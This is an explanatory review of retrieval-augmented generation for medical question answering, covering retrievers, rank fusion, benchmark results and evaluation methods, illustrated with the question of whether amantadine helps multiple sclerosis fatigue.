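# Retrieval-augmented generation in medical question answering: testing models on fixed evidence documents

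## How a medical question answering system retrieves documents and writes an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a two-stage method of answering questions with a language model. First, a search program called the retriever looks through a document collection for text relevant to the question. The language model, called the generator, then receives the question and that text and writes an answer. A piece of text that the retriever can return is called a passage. In medicine, a passage is often the abstract of one journal article.

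Without a search, a language model answers from its learned knowledge, which is limited to what it took from its training data. Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 70 studies in *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, give the example of a question about KP.3, a COVID-19 variant. A model with older training data has no information about it, but a search can supply recent articles. Developers also want answers that a reader can check, so that someone who doubts a statement about a drug can open the trial and look. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a review from 2026, says retrieval can reduce invented statements but not eliminate them, and warns of "apparent transparency". A citation shows which document an answer points to, but the reader still has to check whether that document supports the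 statement.

The simplest medical systems, which Amugongo and colleagues class as "naive" RAG, index the documents, retrieve the ones closest to the question, and generate an answer. One of their examples is a liver disease system whose developers indexed clinical guidelines and passed the closest matches to a GPT model. More advanced designs add steps around the search, such as rewriting the question first, and some newer systems search several times before they answer. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) built the MedRAG toolkit for *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. It lets researchers swap the document collection, the retriever or the generator independently. Its language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but its layout is still current. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision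 Support* (2026) describes a system for questions after surgery that has the same sequence of parts.

### One question and the evidence on it

Suppose a patient types "Does amantadine work for fatigue in multiple sclerosis?" The question follows "Does X work for Y?", one of the templates that *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used to imitate patients. Doctors often prescribe amantadine for this kind of fatigue, and researchers have tested it many times, with mixed results.

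The most important tests of a treatment are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign treatments to patients by chance. This makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in outcome points to the treatment. *Safety and efficacy of amantadine, modafinil, and methylphenidate for fatigue*, a 2021 trial, shows why a comparison matters. Its investigators enrolled 141 patients and gave each of them amantadine, two other drugs and a placebo in random order. Neither the patients nor the assessors knew who was taking what. The average fatigue score, where higher is worse, fell from 51.3 at the start to 41.3 on amantadine. It fell to 40.6 on placebo, so the drop on amantadine is not evidence that the drug works.

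An abstract, the summary at the start of a journal article, gives the aim, the method, the main numbers and the authors' conclusion. Abstracts average 231 words in the trial collection that Yun and colleagues assembled. Because abstracts are free to read and dozens can fit in one prompt, medical RAG systems search them far more often than whole articles. Much of the detail a specialist would want, such as how many patients dropped out and why, may be only in the full text.

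A Cochrane review collects the trials on one treatment by a standard method. The reviewers state in advance where they will search and which trials they will accept, then judge the quality of each trial and combine the results if the data allow. For Cochrane's *The effect of amantadine for the treatment of fatigue* (2007), reviewers searched several databases, wrote to drug companies and researchers, and found 13 relevant publications. Five trials, with 272 patients in total, met the criteria. All five were open to bias, and the improvements were small and inconsistent. The reviewers did not pool the results, because the data were inadequate and the trials measured fatigue in different ways. They concluded that amantadine's benefit was "poorly documented".

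Systematic reviews rank above single trials because one trial can mislead through small numbers or bad luck, and because a writer citing single trials can choose the ones that suit their argument. A systematic review has to account for every trial that meets its criteria, including those with disappointing results. But it can't be more reliable than the trials it includes. The Finnish guideline body Käypä hoito summarised the same Cochrane review in *Amantadine for fatigue in multiple sclerosis* (2007) and graded the evidence D, its lowest level. A review also misses trials published after its search. The Cochrane search ended in July 2006, more than a decade before the placebo-controlled trial with 141 patients.

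Other publications are more favourable to amantadine. *Fatigue Management in Multiple Sclerosis*, a 2016 review, counts at least seven placebo-controlled trials of the drug and describes their results as generally favourable, but warns that the trials were small and lasted only three to six weeks. *Amantadine*, a 2021 review of the drug, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of trials) of 11 trials that also found an improvement. A retriever searching this literature can therefore return relevant passages that support "yes" or equally relevant ones that support "probably not".

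### The collection and its passages

What the retriever can find depends first on what the developers put in. Xiong and colleagues gave MedRAG four sources:

| Collection | Documents | Passages | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 23.9 million | 23.9 million | Titles and abstracts of biomedical articles |
| StatPearls | 9,330 | 301,200 | Reference articles for clinicians |
| Textbooks | 18 | 125,800 | Books that US medical students use for licensing exams |
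| Wikipedia | 6.5 million | 29.9 million | General encyclopedia |

PubMed is the obvious choice for research questions such as the amantadine one, because it holds the abstracts of trials and of Cochrane reviews. It covers more than 36 million articles, and MedRAG uses those with a valid title and abstract. StatPearls and the textbooks explain settled clinical knowledge. In the MedRAG experiments, they helped with exam questions but hardly at all with research questions. Wikipedia supplies general background, and much of it is unrelated to medicine. Developers who cannot choose one source can search all four at once, as MedRAG allows, though Wikipedia then makes up over half of the 54.2 million passages.

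The choice of documents to search can change the answer. Cochrane reviewers noted that many textbooks listed amantadine as a first-choice drug for this fatigue, based on trials that the reviewers judged to be poor. A retriever that searched only textbooks would probably return the recommendation without the reviewers' doubts. Some developers keep the collection small and select the documents by hand. For example, the system in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* searches 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents.

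Long documents need to be split into passages. A PubMed abstract is short enough to serve as one passage, so the two PubMed counts in the table are equal. For StatPearls, MedRAG makes each paragraph a passage and attaches the headings above it as a title. Without the headings, a paragraph that begins "The usual dose is..." would not identify the drug. Textbook passages have at most 1,000 characters. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain*, explain that long passages include irrelevant text, while short ones may lose the context needed to understand a sentence. They got slightly better results by searching short passages and then giving the generator the longer passage around each match.

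### Searching by words

The developers next build an index, so that the retriever need not go through millions of passages for every question. For a search by words, the index lists, for each word, the passages that contain it. The standard way to rank those passages is BM25, a formula from the 1990s. It gives every word of the question a score in every passage and adds the scores up:

word score = rarity × n / (n + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

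Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and k and b are constants, with k usually about 1.2 to 2 and b about 0.5 to 0.8. Rarity is large for a word that few passages contain. For example, if "amantadine" occurred in 5,000 of the 23.9 million abstracts and "for" in half of them (both counts are invented), the usual formula would give "amantadine" a rarity of about 8.5 and "for" a rarity of about 0.7.

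The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise a passage's score. In a passage of average length with k at 1.2, the fraction is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.89 for ten, and it never reaches 1. A single "amantadine" adds about 3.9 to a passage's total, while ten occurrences of "for" add about 0.6. The length term lowers the score of a long passage, which might repeat a word only because it has more words.

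BM25 works well for drug names because it matches exact words. It does not account for meaning, so an abstract that says "tiredness" gets no score for the word "fatigue", and "work" in the patient's question matches a sentence about going back to work. A passage can also score high without addressing the question. *Comparison of the effects of amantadine and ondansetron in treatment of fatigue* (Khazaei, Karevan et al., 2019) reports a trial with 53 multiple sclerosis patients. Its abstract contains all the important words of the question, but the trial compares two drugs, and a difference between them does not establish that either is better than a placebo.

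### Searching by learned vectors

The other common method compares texts by meaning, or something close to it. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and is trained to place related texts near each other. *MedCPT* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes such a retriever for medicine, with one encoder for questions and another for articles. To compare a question with an article, the program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The developers can compute the article vectors in advance, so when a question arrives, the program has only the short question to encode before it looks up the nearest article vectors.

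Jin and colleagues extracted 255 million training pairs from PubMed search logs for 2020 to 2022. Each pair contains a search and an article that the searcher clicked. Training goes through the pairs in batches, adjusting the encoders to raise each search's product with the clicked article and lower its products with the other articles in the batch. Pairs with more clicks count for more. After enough batches, the encoders can place a question about tiredness close to an abstract about fatigue.

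That flexibility can also lead MedCPT to return the wrong articles. Jin and colleagues give the example of a search for the gene MAP3K3, which also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. For the patient's question, MedCPT might similarly return a trial of modafinil, another drug that doctors try for the same fatigue. To improve the ranking, MedCPT has a second component, a re-ranker, which processes the question together with one article at a time. The re-ranker is more accurate but much slower, so it runs only on the articles at the top of the first ranking.

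Li and Zhu (2026) found in *MRAG* that a general-purpose encoder did at least as well on medical questions as MedCPT, which was trained on medical data, so medical training may matter less for encoders than it once did.

### Merging the two rankings

Because BM25 and vector search fail in different places, many systems run both and merge the results. The scores themselves are hard to add, since a BM25 total and a product of vectors are on unrelated scales. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the difficulty by ignoring scores. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced it in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. Each passage gets, from each ranking, one divided by 60 plus its rank, and the program adds these up:

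fused score = sum over the rankings of 1 / (60 + rank)

The following example uses invented ranks from the two retrievers for three of the amantadine abstracts. The method consists entirely of arithmetic on the ranks.

| Passage | BM25 rank | MedCPT rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane review | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| 2021 placebo-controlled trial | 6 | 1 | 1/66 + 1/61 = 0.0315 |
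| Khazaei and colleagues, amantadine against ondansetron | 1 | 12 | 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303 |

The Cochrane review comes out first, although neither retriever ranked it first, because the constant 60 flattens the differences near the top of each list. Fairly high places in both rankings therefore count for more than a first place in one. With 0 instead of 60, the order would be the 2021 trial, the ondansetron comparison, then the Cochrane review. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot experiment, found it close to the best value, and reported that the choice was "not critical" because, averaged over many searches, the quality of the fused ranking changed little between 0 and 500. For a single question with a handful of passages, as here, the constant can still decide which passage comes first.

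MedRAG can merge the rankings from two retrievers, BM25 and MedCPT, or from those two and two more. Xiong and colleagues recommend merging only BM25 and MedCPT for PubMed, where the other two retrievers are weaker and make the merged ranking worse. Some developers instead combine the retrievers' scores directly, after choosing a weight for each one.

These formulas don't measure the quality of the evidence. BM25 counts words, MedCPT reflects what searchers clicked on, and fusion combines their results. A Cochrane review therefore gets no advantage over an uncontrolled study of 12 patients for its stronger evidence. Developers can add information about evidence quality, and *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval* (2024) reports better answers when publication year and number of citations are taken into account. It leaves the strength of the study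 design, which medical researchers assess with systems such as GRADE, to future work.

### From the top passages to an answer

The retriever adds only the first k passages of the final ranking to the prompt. MedRAG uses 32 by default, the postoperative system uses 20, and Li and Zhu use 8 in both of their studies. A larger k is less likely to leave out the one passage needed to answer the question, but it also fills the prompt with barely relevant passages.

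The program then assembles a text prompt from an instruction, the retrieved passages and the question. MedRAG instructs the model to act as a medical expert, use the documents and reason step by step before choosing from listed options. Patients need an answer in prose, so the prompt that Yun and colleagues wrote is closer to what they need. It asks for a short rationale and a precise answer of about 150 words, with an article's identifying number in brackets after each fact.

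If the retrieved passages include the 2021 trial and the Cochrane review, a good generator might write: "Probably not. In a trial of 141 patients, fatigue improved about as much on placebo as on amantadine (article 1). An earlier review of five trials found the evidence poor (article 2)." If they include the 2016 review and the favourable meta-analysis instead, the same generator could write that amantadine gives a modest benefit and cite its sources just as accurately. The second answer would be faithful to its passages but would still mislead the patient.

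The generator can also write things its passages don't support, because the passages are only added to the prompt and the model can still use what it learned in training. A model trained on textbooks that call amantadine the first-choice drug may repeat that claim even when a retrieved abstract contradicts it, and may even cite that abstract as the source. Xiong and colleagues also found that models could do worse on exam questions with eight or fewer passages than with none, and they suggest that the limited evidence kept the models from using what they had learned.

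Li and Zhu estimated how often documents help by comparing the probability that an older model, LLaMA-2 13B, assigned to the correct answer without documents and with eight retrieved ones. Across 27,900 queries, the documents raised that probability for only 17.9%. Most of the queries were general exam questions or exercises in labelling names in text, and the result also depends on how well the retriever did, so the figure may not hold for medical questions. Li and Zhu labelled the queries with these results and trained a classifier to decide whether to search, so their system answers some questions using only what the generator learned in training.

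## How whole systems are scored, and what the score hides

Developers usually test whether retrieval helps by asking a language model the same questions with and without a retriever and comparing the scores. This is an end-to-end test because the retriever chooses the documents, as it would in use. An early example in medicine is the MIRAGE benchmark, which Xiong and colleagues published in 2024 with the MedRAG toolkit.

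MIRAGE has 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five older datasets. MMLU-Med, MedQA-US and MedMCQA contain medical exam questions. PubMedQA and BioASQ contain questions about research findings, with the options yes, no and maybe in PubMedQA and yes and no in BioASQ. The model sees the options, but the retriever searches with the question alone, because someone with a real medical question has no list of possible answers. The headline score is the average of the five accuracies. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest model in the test:

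| Dataset | Questions | GPT-4 alone (%) | GPT-4 with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 1,089 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| MedQA-US | 1,273 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| BioASQ | 618 | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| Average of the five | 7,663 | 73.4 | 80.0 |

Retrieval raised GPT-4's average score by 6.5 points, but lowered its score on all three exam datasets. The whole gain came from the two research datasets, PubMedQA and BioASQ. The average gives each dataset the same weight, although these two hold only 15% of the questions. If every question counted equally, retrieval would raise GPT-4's score from 74.2% to 74.6%, which is 32 more correct answers out of 7,663.

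PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts, and the dataset normally supplies each question with its abstract. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstracts, and GPT-4 without retrieval scored 39.6%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. But the abstracts were still in the collection that the retriever searched, and it ranked the right one first for 79.6% of the questions. Much of the 31-point gain from retrieval therefore reflects how well the retriever finds one particular abstract. The patient's question about amantadine is harder, because no single abstract settles it and the relevant ones disagree.

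The exam questions have no labels showing which passages contain the answer, so Xiong and colleagues could not score the retriever on them. GPT-4's lower exam scores with retrieval might come from useless passages or from a failure to use good ones. Chance may also explain part of the small drops on MMLU-Med and MedQA-US, but it is unlikely to explain the drop on MedMCQA. GPT-3.5 gained between 1.6 and 2.8 points on each exam dataset with the same retriever and collection, so passages that helped the weaker model apparently led GPT-4 to get some questions wrong.

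### Scoring the search, the citations and the answer

Finding where a system goes wrong requires examining what happens between the question and the answer. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) did this by hand in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. In the December 2026 revision, 18 medical experts (nine students and nine doctors in specialist training) made 80,482 judgments on 200 questions. Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and half imitate the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered every question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 published studies to choose a typical retrieval design, in which MedCPT searched the MedRAG sources plus a set of clinical guidelines and the model received the top 16 passages.

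Most of the scoring depends on must-have statements, which are single facts that an adequate answer has to contain. Doctors had already marked these for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from experts' explanations of the answers, and in a sample of 293 statements its choices agreed with a medical student's 81% of the time. The 200 questions have 1,924 must-have statements, or nearly ten each. A passage on the right topic counts as relevant only if it fully or partly supports at least one of them.

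Suppose an expert lists four must-have statements for the amantadine question: the trials had mixed results, any benefit over placebo is small, many of the trials were open to bias, and people with kidney disease need a lower dose. The retriever returns four passages. The Cochrane review supports the statements about results, benefit and bias. The 2021 trial supports only the one about benefit. The comparison with ondansetron and a trial of modafinil support none. The model then writes, "Amantadine is probably no better than placebo for this fatigue, and it has no side effects," and cites the 2021 trial and the ondansetron comparison. The measures would come out like this:

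| Stage | Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Precision | Retrieved passages that are relevant | 2 of 4 |
| Search | Coverage | Must-have statements that at least one retrieved passage supports | 3 of 4 |
| Citation | Precision | Cited passages that are relevant | 1 of 2 |
| Citation | Recall | Relevant passages that the answer cites | 1 of 2 |
| Answer | Factuality | Statements in the answer that are true | 1 of 2 |
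| Answer | Completeness | Must-have statements that the answer contains | 1 of 4 |

In the real test, only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant on average, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Coverage was better for patient questions (53.6%) than for exam questions (27.8%), probably because an exam question describes a patient and leaves the reader to work out which disease to look up. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2025) had already reported similarly poor retrieval. Precision among the top five passages was 0.15, or less than one relevant passage per question on average, and the four open models tested scored higher without retrieval.

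The models then used only part of the relevant evidence the search had found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages in its prompt, and only 41.3% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. The passages it cited covered 30.6% of the must-have statements, compared with 40.7% for all 16 retrieved passages. No retrieved passage matched 11.1% of GPT-4o's references or 34.5% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues looked up a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

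The answers got slightly worse with retrieval. Kim and colleagues count an answer as factual only if every statement in it is factual. GPT-4o gave 136 factual answers out of 200 (68%) without retrieval and 124 out of 200 (62%) with it. The share of single statements that were factual fell by only 1.6 points, a smaller drop because one false statement is enough to fail a long answer. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual, so the size of either drop is uncertain. The completeness of whole answers fell by 2.5 points.

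With retrieval, GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set of 308 exam questions barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.5%. A developer with only that number would conclude that retrieval made no difference. The number would not show that GPT-4o named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but did not look at safety. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama included material from passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

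Kim and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's completeness on the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. When GPT-4o received a supporting passage and cited it, completeness was higher with retrieval (66.8% against 63.7%). When it received the passage but did not cite it, completeness was lower (58.8% against 63.2%). Completeness was also lower when the search missed the evidence (56.4% against 58.1%), so GPT-4o sometimes left out facts that it had stated without retrieval. These associations don't show that citing a passage improved the answer, because a model is also more likely to cite a passage about a fact it would have stated anyway.

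### Two repairs to the search

Kim and colleagues next tried two repairs. The first rewrites the query by having the model answer the question without any documents, then searching with that draft, including its reasoning, instead of the original question. This helps when the question only describes symptoms, because the draft names a disease that the retriever can look up. It can fail when the draft names the wrong disease. For one sick child, the draft pointed to parvovirus, so the retriever returned passages about that and missed the evidence for the real diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

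The second repair is a filter, which Kim and colleagues built by training Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 question-passage pairs that the experts had already labelled. The filter classifies each of the top 256 passages by whether it contains supporting evidence, and the best-ranked passages it keeps go to the generator. If it keeps none, the generator answers without any passages. The filter makes many mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.62 out of 1. This score combines the share of kept passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that the filter keeps.

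They tested both repairs together on 2,374 new questions from five exam-style benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for four of the nine models:

| Model | No retrieval (%) | Usual search (%) | Repaired search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

All nine models did better with the repaired search than with the usual one, by 0.4 to 4.5 points. Each model received the same question in both conditions, so the improvement must come from the passages. This is good evidence that the usual search was part of the problem. Seven of the nine models also did better with the repaired search than with no retrieval, though the gains were mostly smaller for stronger models. The two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did best with no documents.

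The usual search lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.6 points, more than chance would explain. The repaired search lowered it by 1.0 point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so there may be no loss. On 1,278 clinical cases from the JAMA medical journals, the score fell by 5.0 points with the usual search and 1.0 with the repaired one.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned most of what the textbooks and abstracts contain and what the benchmarks test, so relevant passages add little, while irrelevant ones can still mislead it. The trend across the nine models fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly. Leaving out questions that the models might have memorised changed little. Some of GPT-5.4's recovery may also come simply from the filter removing passages, which brings the system closer to the model working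 alone, and GPT-5.4 does well alone.

The benchmarks rarely include questions about a guideline published last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records. Retrieval could help strong models much more with such questions.

### Two explanations for the same small gain

Other researchers have seen equally small gains and blamed the generator. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, on ten medical datasets. They combined four search methods (BM25, MedCPT, a fusion of the two, and an older word-matching method) with four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies. Retrieval typically changed the scores by only one or two points.

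ROUGE-L, the main score for the written answers, measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, retrieving from the best collection raised the average score from 13.1 to 14.2 out of 100. The largest gains were on BioASQ with PubMed as the collection, where the same model's score rose from 21.7 to 27.4. As in MIRAGE, retrieval helped most when the questions came from the literature being searched.

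ROUGE-L is a poor guide to medical correctness. If the reference answer is "Amantadine does not improve fatigue," the wrong answer "Amantadine does improve fatigue" scores 89, and the correct answer "Probably not, patients felt no better than on placebo" scores 14. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares meaning more than exact words, and the differences were just as small. Comparing an answer with a reference also cannot show whether the model took it from the passages or from its learned knowledge.

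On multiple-choice questions, retrieval often lowered scores. Mistral-7B scored 75.7% without retrieval and between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-70B scored 86.4% without retrieval and between 82.3% and 86.9% with it.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence, partly because changing the retriever or the collection made little difference, while changing the model made a large one. But similar scores with textbooks and Yahoo Answers could mean either that the models ignore good passages or that neither collection supplies the facts the questions need. The precision and coverage that Kim and colleagues measured make the second explanation plausible.

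A simple calculation shows why the gain alone cannot decide between them. Let p be the share of questions for which the retriever finds useful passages. Let the benefit be the points that a model gains on those questions, and the harm the points that it loses on the others, where the passages only distract it. Then:

gain = p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm

Two systems with the same end-to-end score can need different improvements. In an invented example, system A's retriever finds useful passages for 30% of the questions, and the model gains 10 points when it has them and loses 2 when it doesn't. The overall gain is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points. System B's retriever succeeds for 90% of the questions, but the model gains only 2 points from useful passages and also loses 2 without them. Its overall gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points. A perfect retriever would raise A's gain to 10 points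 but B's only to 2, so A's developers should work on the search and B's on the model.

Deciding between the two cases takes a test in which the model certainly has useful documents. Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran one that comes close. Another language model, acting as judge, read the passages that each search method had returned for questions from PubMedQA. They then picked 100 questions for which, according to the judge, all four methods had returned enough information to answer. In a second condition, they added 20 unrelated documents to the passages. Part of the results:

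| Model | No documents (%) | BM25 passages (%) | MedCPT passages (%) | BM25 passages plus 20 unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 44 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 54 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 36 | 25 |

The two Qwen models gained nothing from passages that the judge had marked as containing the answer, which supports the claim that some models use evidence badly. The Llama models gained 17 and 25 points from the BM25 passages, far more than in the main experiment, so a better search would probably have helped them a great deal. Neither poor use of evidence nor poor search explains the results for all five models.

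The test has several weaknesses. A language model decided which passages were sufficient, and it may have been wrong. Each search method supplied different passages for the same questions, so a difference between BM25 and MedCPT may reflect which documents each found, how many were useful, or how clearly they were written. With 100 questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Qwen's small losses are weak evidence of a real effect. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments "do not directly measure evidence utilization or grounding". A cleaner test would give every model the same documents, including the abstract from which the question was written.

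Unrelated documents reduced accuracy the most. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 66% to 26%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Such errors are harder to attribute to one component, because the retriever should not have returned the irrelevant passage and the model should not have used it. Kim and colleagues treat the passages about the comic-book character as a search failure that a filter can fix, but one could equally say that a competent generator would have ignored them. Their results show that better passages help, but not how well a better generator could have answered with the bad ones.

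### One guideline, five models

Some of the disagreement comes from the questions and the collection. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) built a test in which both favoured retrieval. Their collection was a single document, the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth, and they wrote 50 questions from it, such as how strongly it recommends a treatment. Five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered the questions with and without the guideline. In the runs with the guideline, a retriever that merged word and vector rankings gave the model the five best passages.

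The five passages included the right section of the guideline 92% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5 and was not told which answers had used the guideline. Retrieval raised the average rating by 0.64 points. The three weaker models gained between 0.72 and 0.94. DeepSeek gained 0.36 and GPT-5 gained 0.30, and chance could explain either gain. The share of answers with invented or contradicted claims fell from 42% to 4%, and every model improved on this measure.

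This looks like the pattern Kim and colleagues found, with smaller gains for stronger models. But when Vollmer and colleagues asked 25 more questions from the same guideline, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as any of the weaker models, and GPT-5 gained 0.64. A model's strength therefore cannot fully explain its gain. The gain depends on whether the model already knows the answer, and even a strong model may not remember the details of one German guideline. Vollmer and colleagues also point out that a strong model near the top of a five-point scale has little room to improve.

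Vollmer and colleagues also tested DeepSeek with the correct guideline section supplied directly, without a search. Its average rating was 4.08 without the guideline, 4.44 with retrieval and 4.96 with the correct section. Retrieval therefore produced about two-fifths of the improvement that the correct section did, even though the search nearly always found that section. The other passages in the prompt may have distracted the model, or the retrieved piece may have been too short. Vollmer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to both the search and the generator. They tested only one model this way, so the proportions may differ for others.

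Three surgeons rated the answers without being told which system had written them, and Vollmer and colleagues deleted all citations so that these would not give the answers away. When asked to guess which answers had used the guideline, the surgeons were still right 98.5% of the time, so they might have given higher marks to answers they expected to be better. The ratings also drifted, with one system's average rising from 3.80 to 4.78 between two rounds of scoring. Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied more on the automated judge, and most of all on measures that a program computes from the search records. The judge is not fully independent of the human ratings, because they checked it against the same three surgeons.

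The measured rate of invented claims depends heavily on the method too. When Mistral Small 3.2 answered without the guideline, the surgeons flagged invented claims in 1.3% of its answers in an earlier round, while the automated judge flagged them in 36% in the later experiment. The answers came from different runs, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this wide suggests that the surgeons and the judge were counting different things. The reference answers come from the German guideline, so the judge might also have flagged a model for following another country's recommendations.

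### How often researchers score the retriever

Few researchers score retrieval separately, even though end-to-end scores leave many questions unanswered. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 studies of health care systems that use retrieval, published or posted between 2024 and May 2026. Of these, 47 (29.9%) scored retrieval separately, and the other 110 judged the final output or described examples. In 116 studies (73.9%), the researchers did not check whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer.

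Zhao and colleagues explain that when a system is scored only as a whole, it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from a failed search, a poor choice among the passages or a mistake in the writing. Improvements are just as hard to trace, so a team that changes its retriever and its prompt together may credit the retriever with a gain that came from the prompt. A weak score might also result from how the developers split the documents.

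*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) sorts one system's errors on MedQA by cause. The system searches images of document pages, and can search again with a new query if the first attempt fails. In 35.9% of the errors, no relevant page was among the top 100. In 19.7%, a filter had dropped a relevant page, and in 14.9%, a rewritten query had drifted off topic. In the remaining 29.5%, the model had a relevant page but reasoned wrongly. About 70% of the errors thus arose before the model wrote its answer, which agrees better with Kim and colleagues than with Nourbakhsh and colleagues. However, one person assigned all the causes and gave each error only one, though an answer can go wrong for several reasons.

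*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) examines successes as well as errors. It records whether the retrieved passages contain the answer and whether the model's response stays close to those passages, which gives four possible outcomes. The system may find the answer and use it, find it and ignore it, miss it and set the irrelevant passages aside, or miss it and respond as if the passages supported its response. In the paper's experiments, 33.9% of responses were of the last kind, which it calls "lucky guesses", and the share of evidence-based successes was 14% below the overall accuracy. The automatic check for whether a passage contains the answer looks for matching words or similar sentences. It can miss a passage that gives the answer in other terms, so the share of lucky guesses may be too high.

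A correct answer that its cited source doesn't support can be harmless in an exam, but a patient or doctor who follows the citation won't find evidence for the answer there. Only 12 of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed checked whether citations were correct. Nine tested how a system handles contradictory sources, the main difficulty with the amantadine question.

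## What keeping the documents fixed isolates

Suppose the patient who asked "Does amantadine work for fatigue in multiple sclerosis?" rephrases the question as "Does amantadine help if MS makes you tired all the time?" The new answer may be worse because the generator responds differently to the new wording, even with the same passages. The retriever may also return different passages, because BM25 now matches "tired" instead of "fatigue". An end-to-end test measures both effects together. A fixed-document test gives the generator the same passages for both questions, so retrieval can't contribute to any difference between the answers.

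### Splitting a change in the score

Let f(q, D) be the expected score of the answer to question q with documents D. It is an average over many attempts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In a real system the retriever chooses the documents, so D = R(q), where R is the retriever. If the patient rewords q as q2, the retriever returns R(q2), and the score changes by

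total change = f(q2, R(q2)) − f(q, R(q))

To split this change, a researcher needs a score that no user would ever see: f(q2, R(q)), the score for the reworded question with the documents found for the original one. Adding this score and subtracting it again leaves the total as it was, but turns one difference into two:

total change = [f(q2, R(q)) − f(q, R(q))] + [f(q2, R(q2)) − f(q2, R(q))]

The bracket before the plus sign is the effect of the wording, because only the question changes inside it. The bracket after the plus sign is the effect of the documents, because the question stays as q2 while the documents change.

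Here is an invented example. The scores could be the average share of must-have statements that the answers contain.

| | Documents found for the original question | Documents found for the reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Reworded question | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A user of the whole system sees the score fall from 0.80 to 0.65, a change of −0.15. The formula splits this into −0.04 for the wording (0.76 − 0.80) and −0.11 for the documents (0.65 − 0.76). If a researcher instead changes the documents before the question, the split is −0.08 for the documents (0.72 − 0.80) and −0.07 for the wording (0.65 − 0.72). Both splits add up to −0.15, and neither is more correct.

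The split depends on the order because the two effects interact. If they simply added up, changing both would cost 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 and leave a score of 0.68. The actual score is 0.65, so the combination costs another 0.03. Epidemiologists calculate an interaction in the same way, and the formula in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the same result here:

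interaction = 0.65 − 0.76 − 0.72 + 0.80 = −0.03

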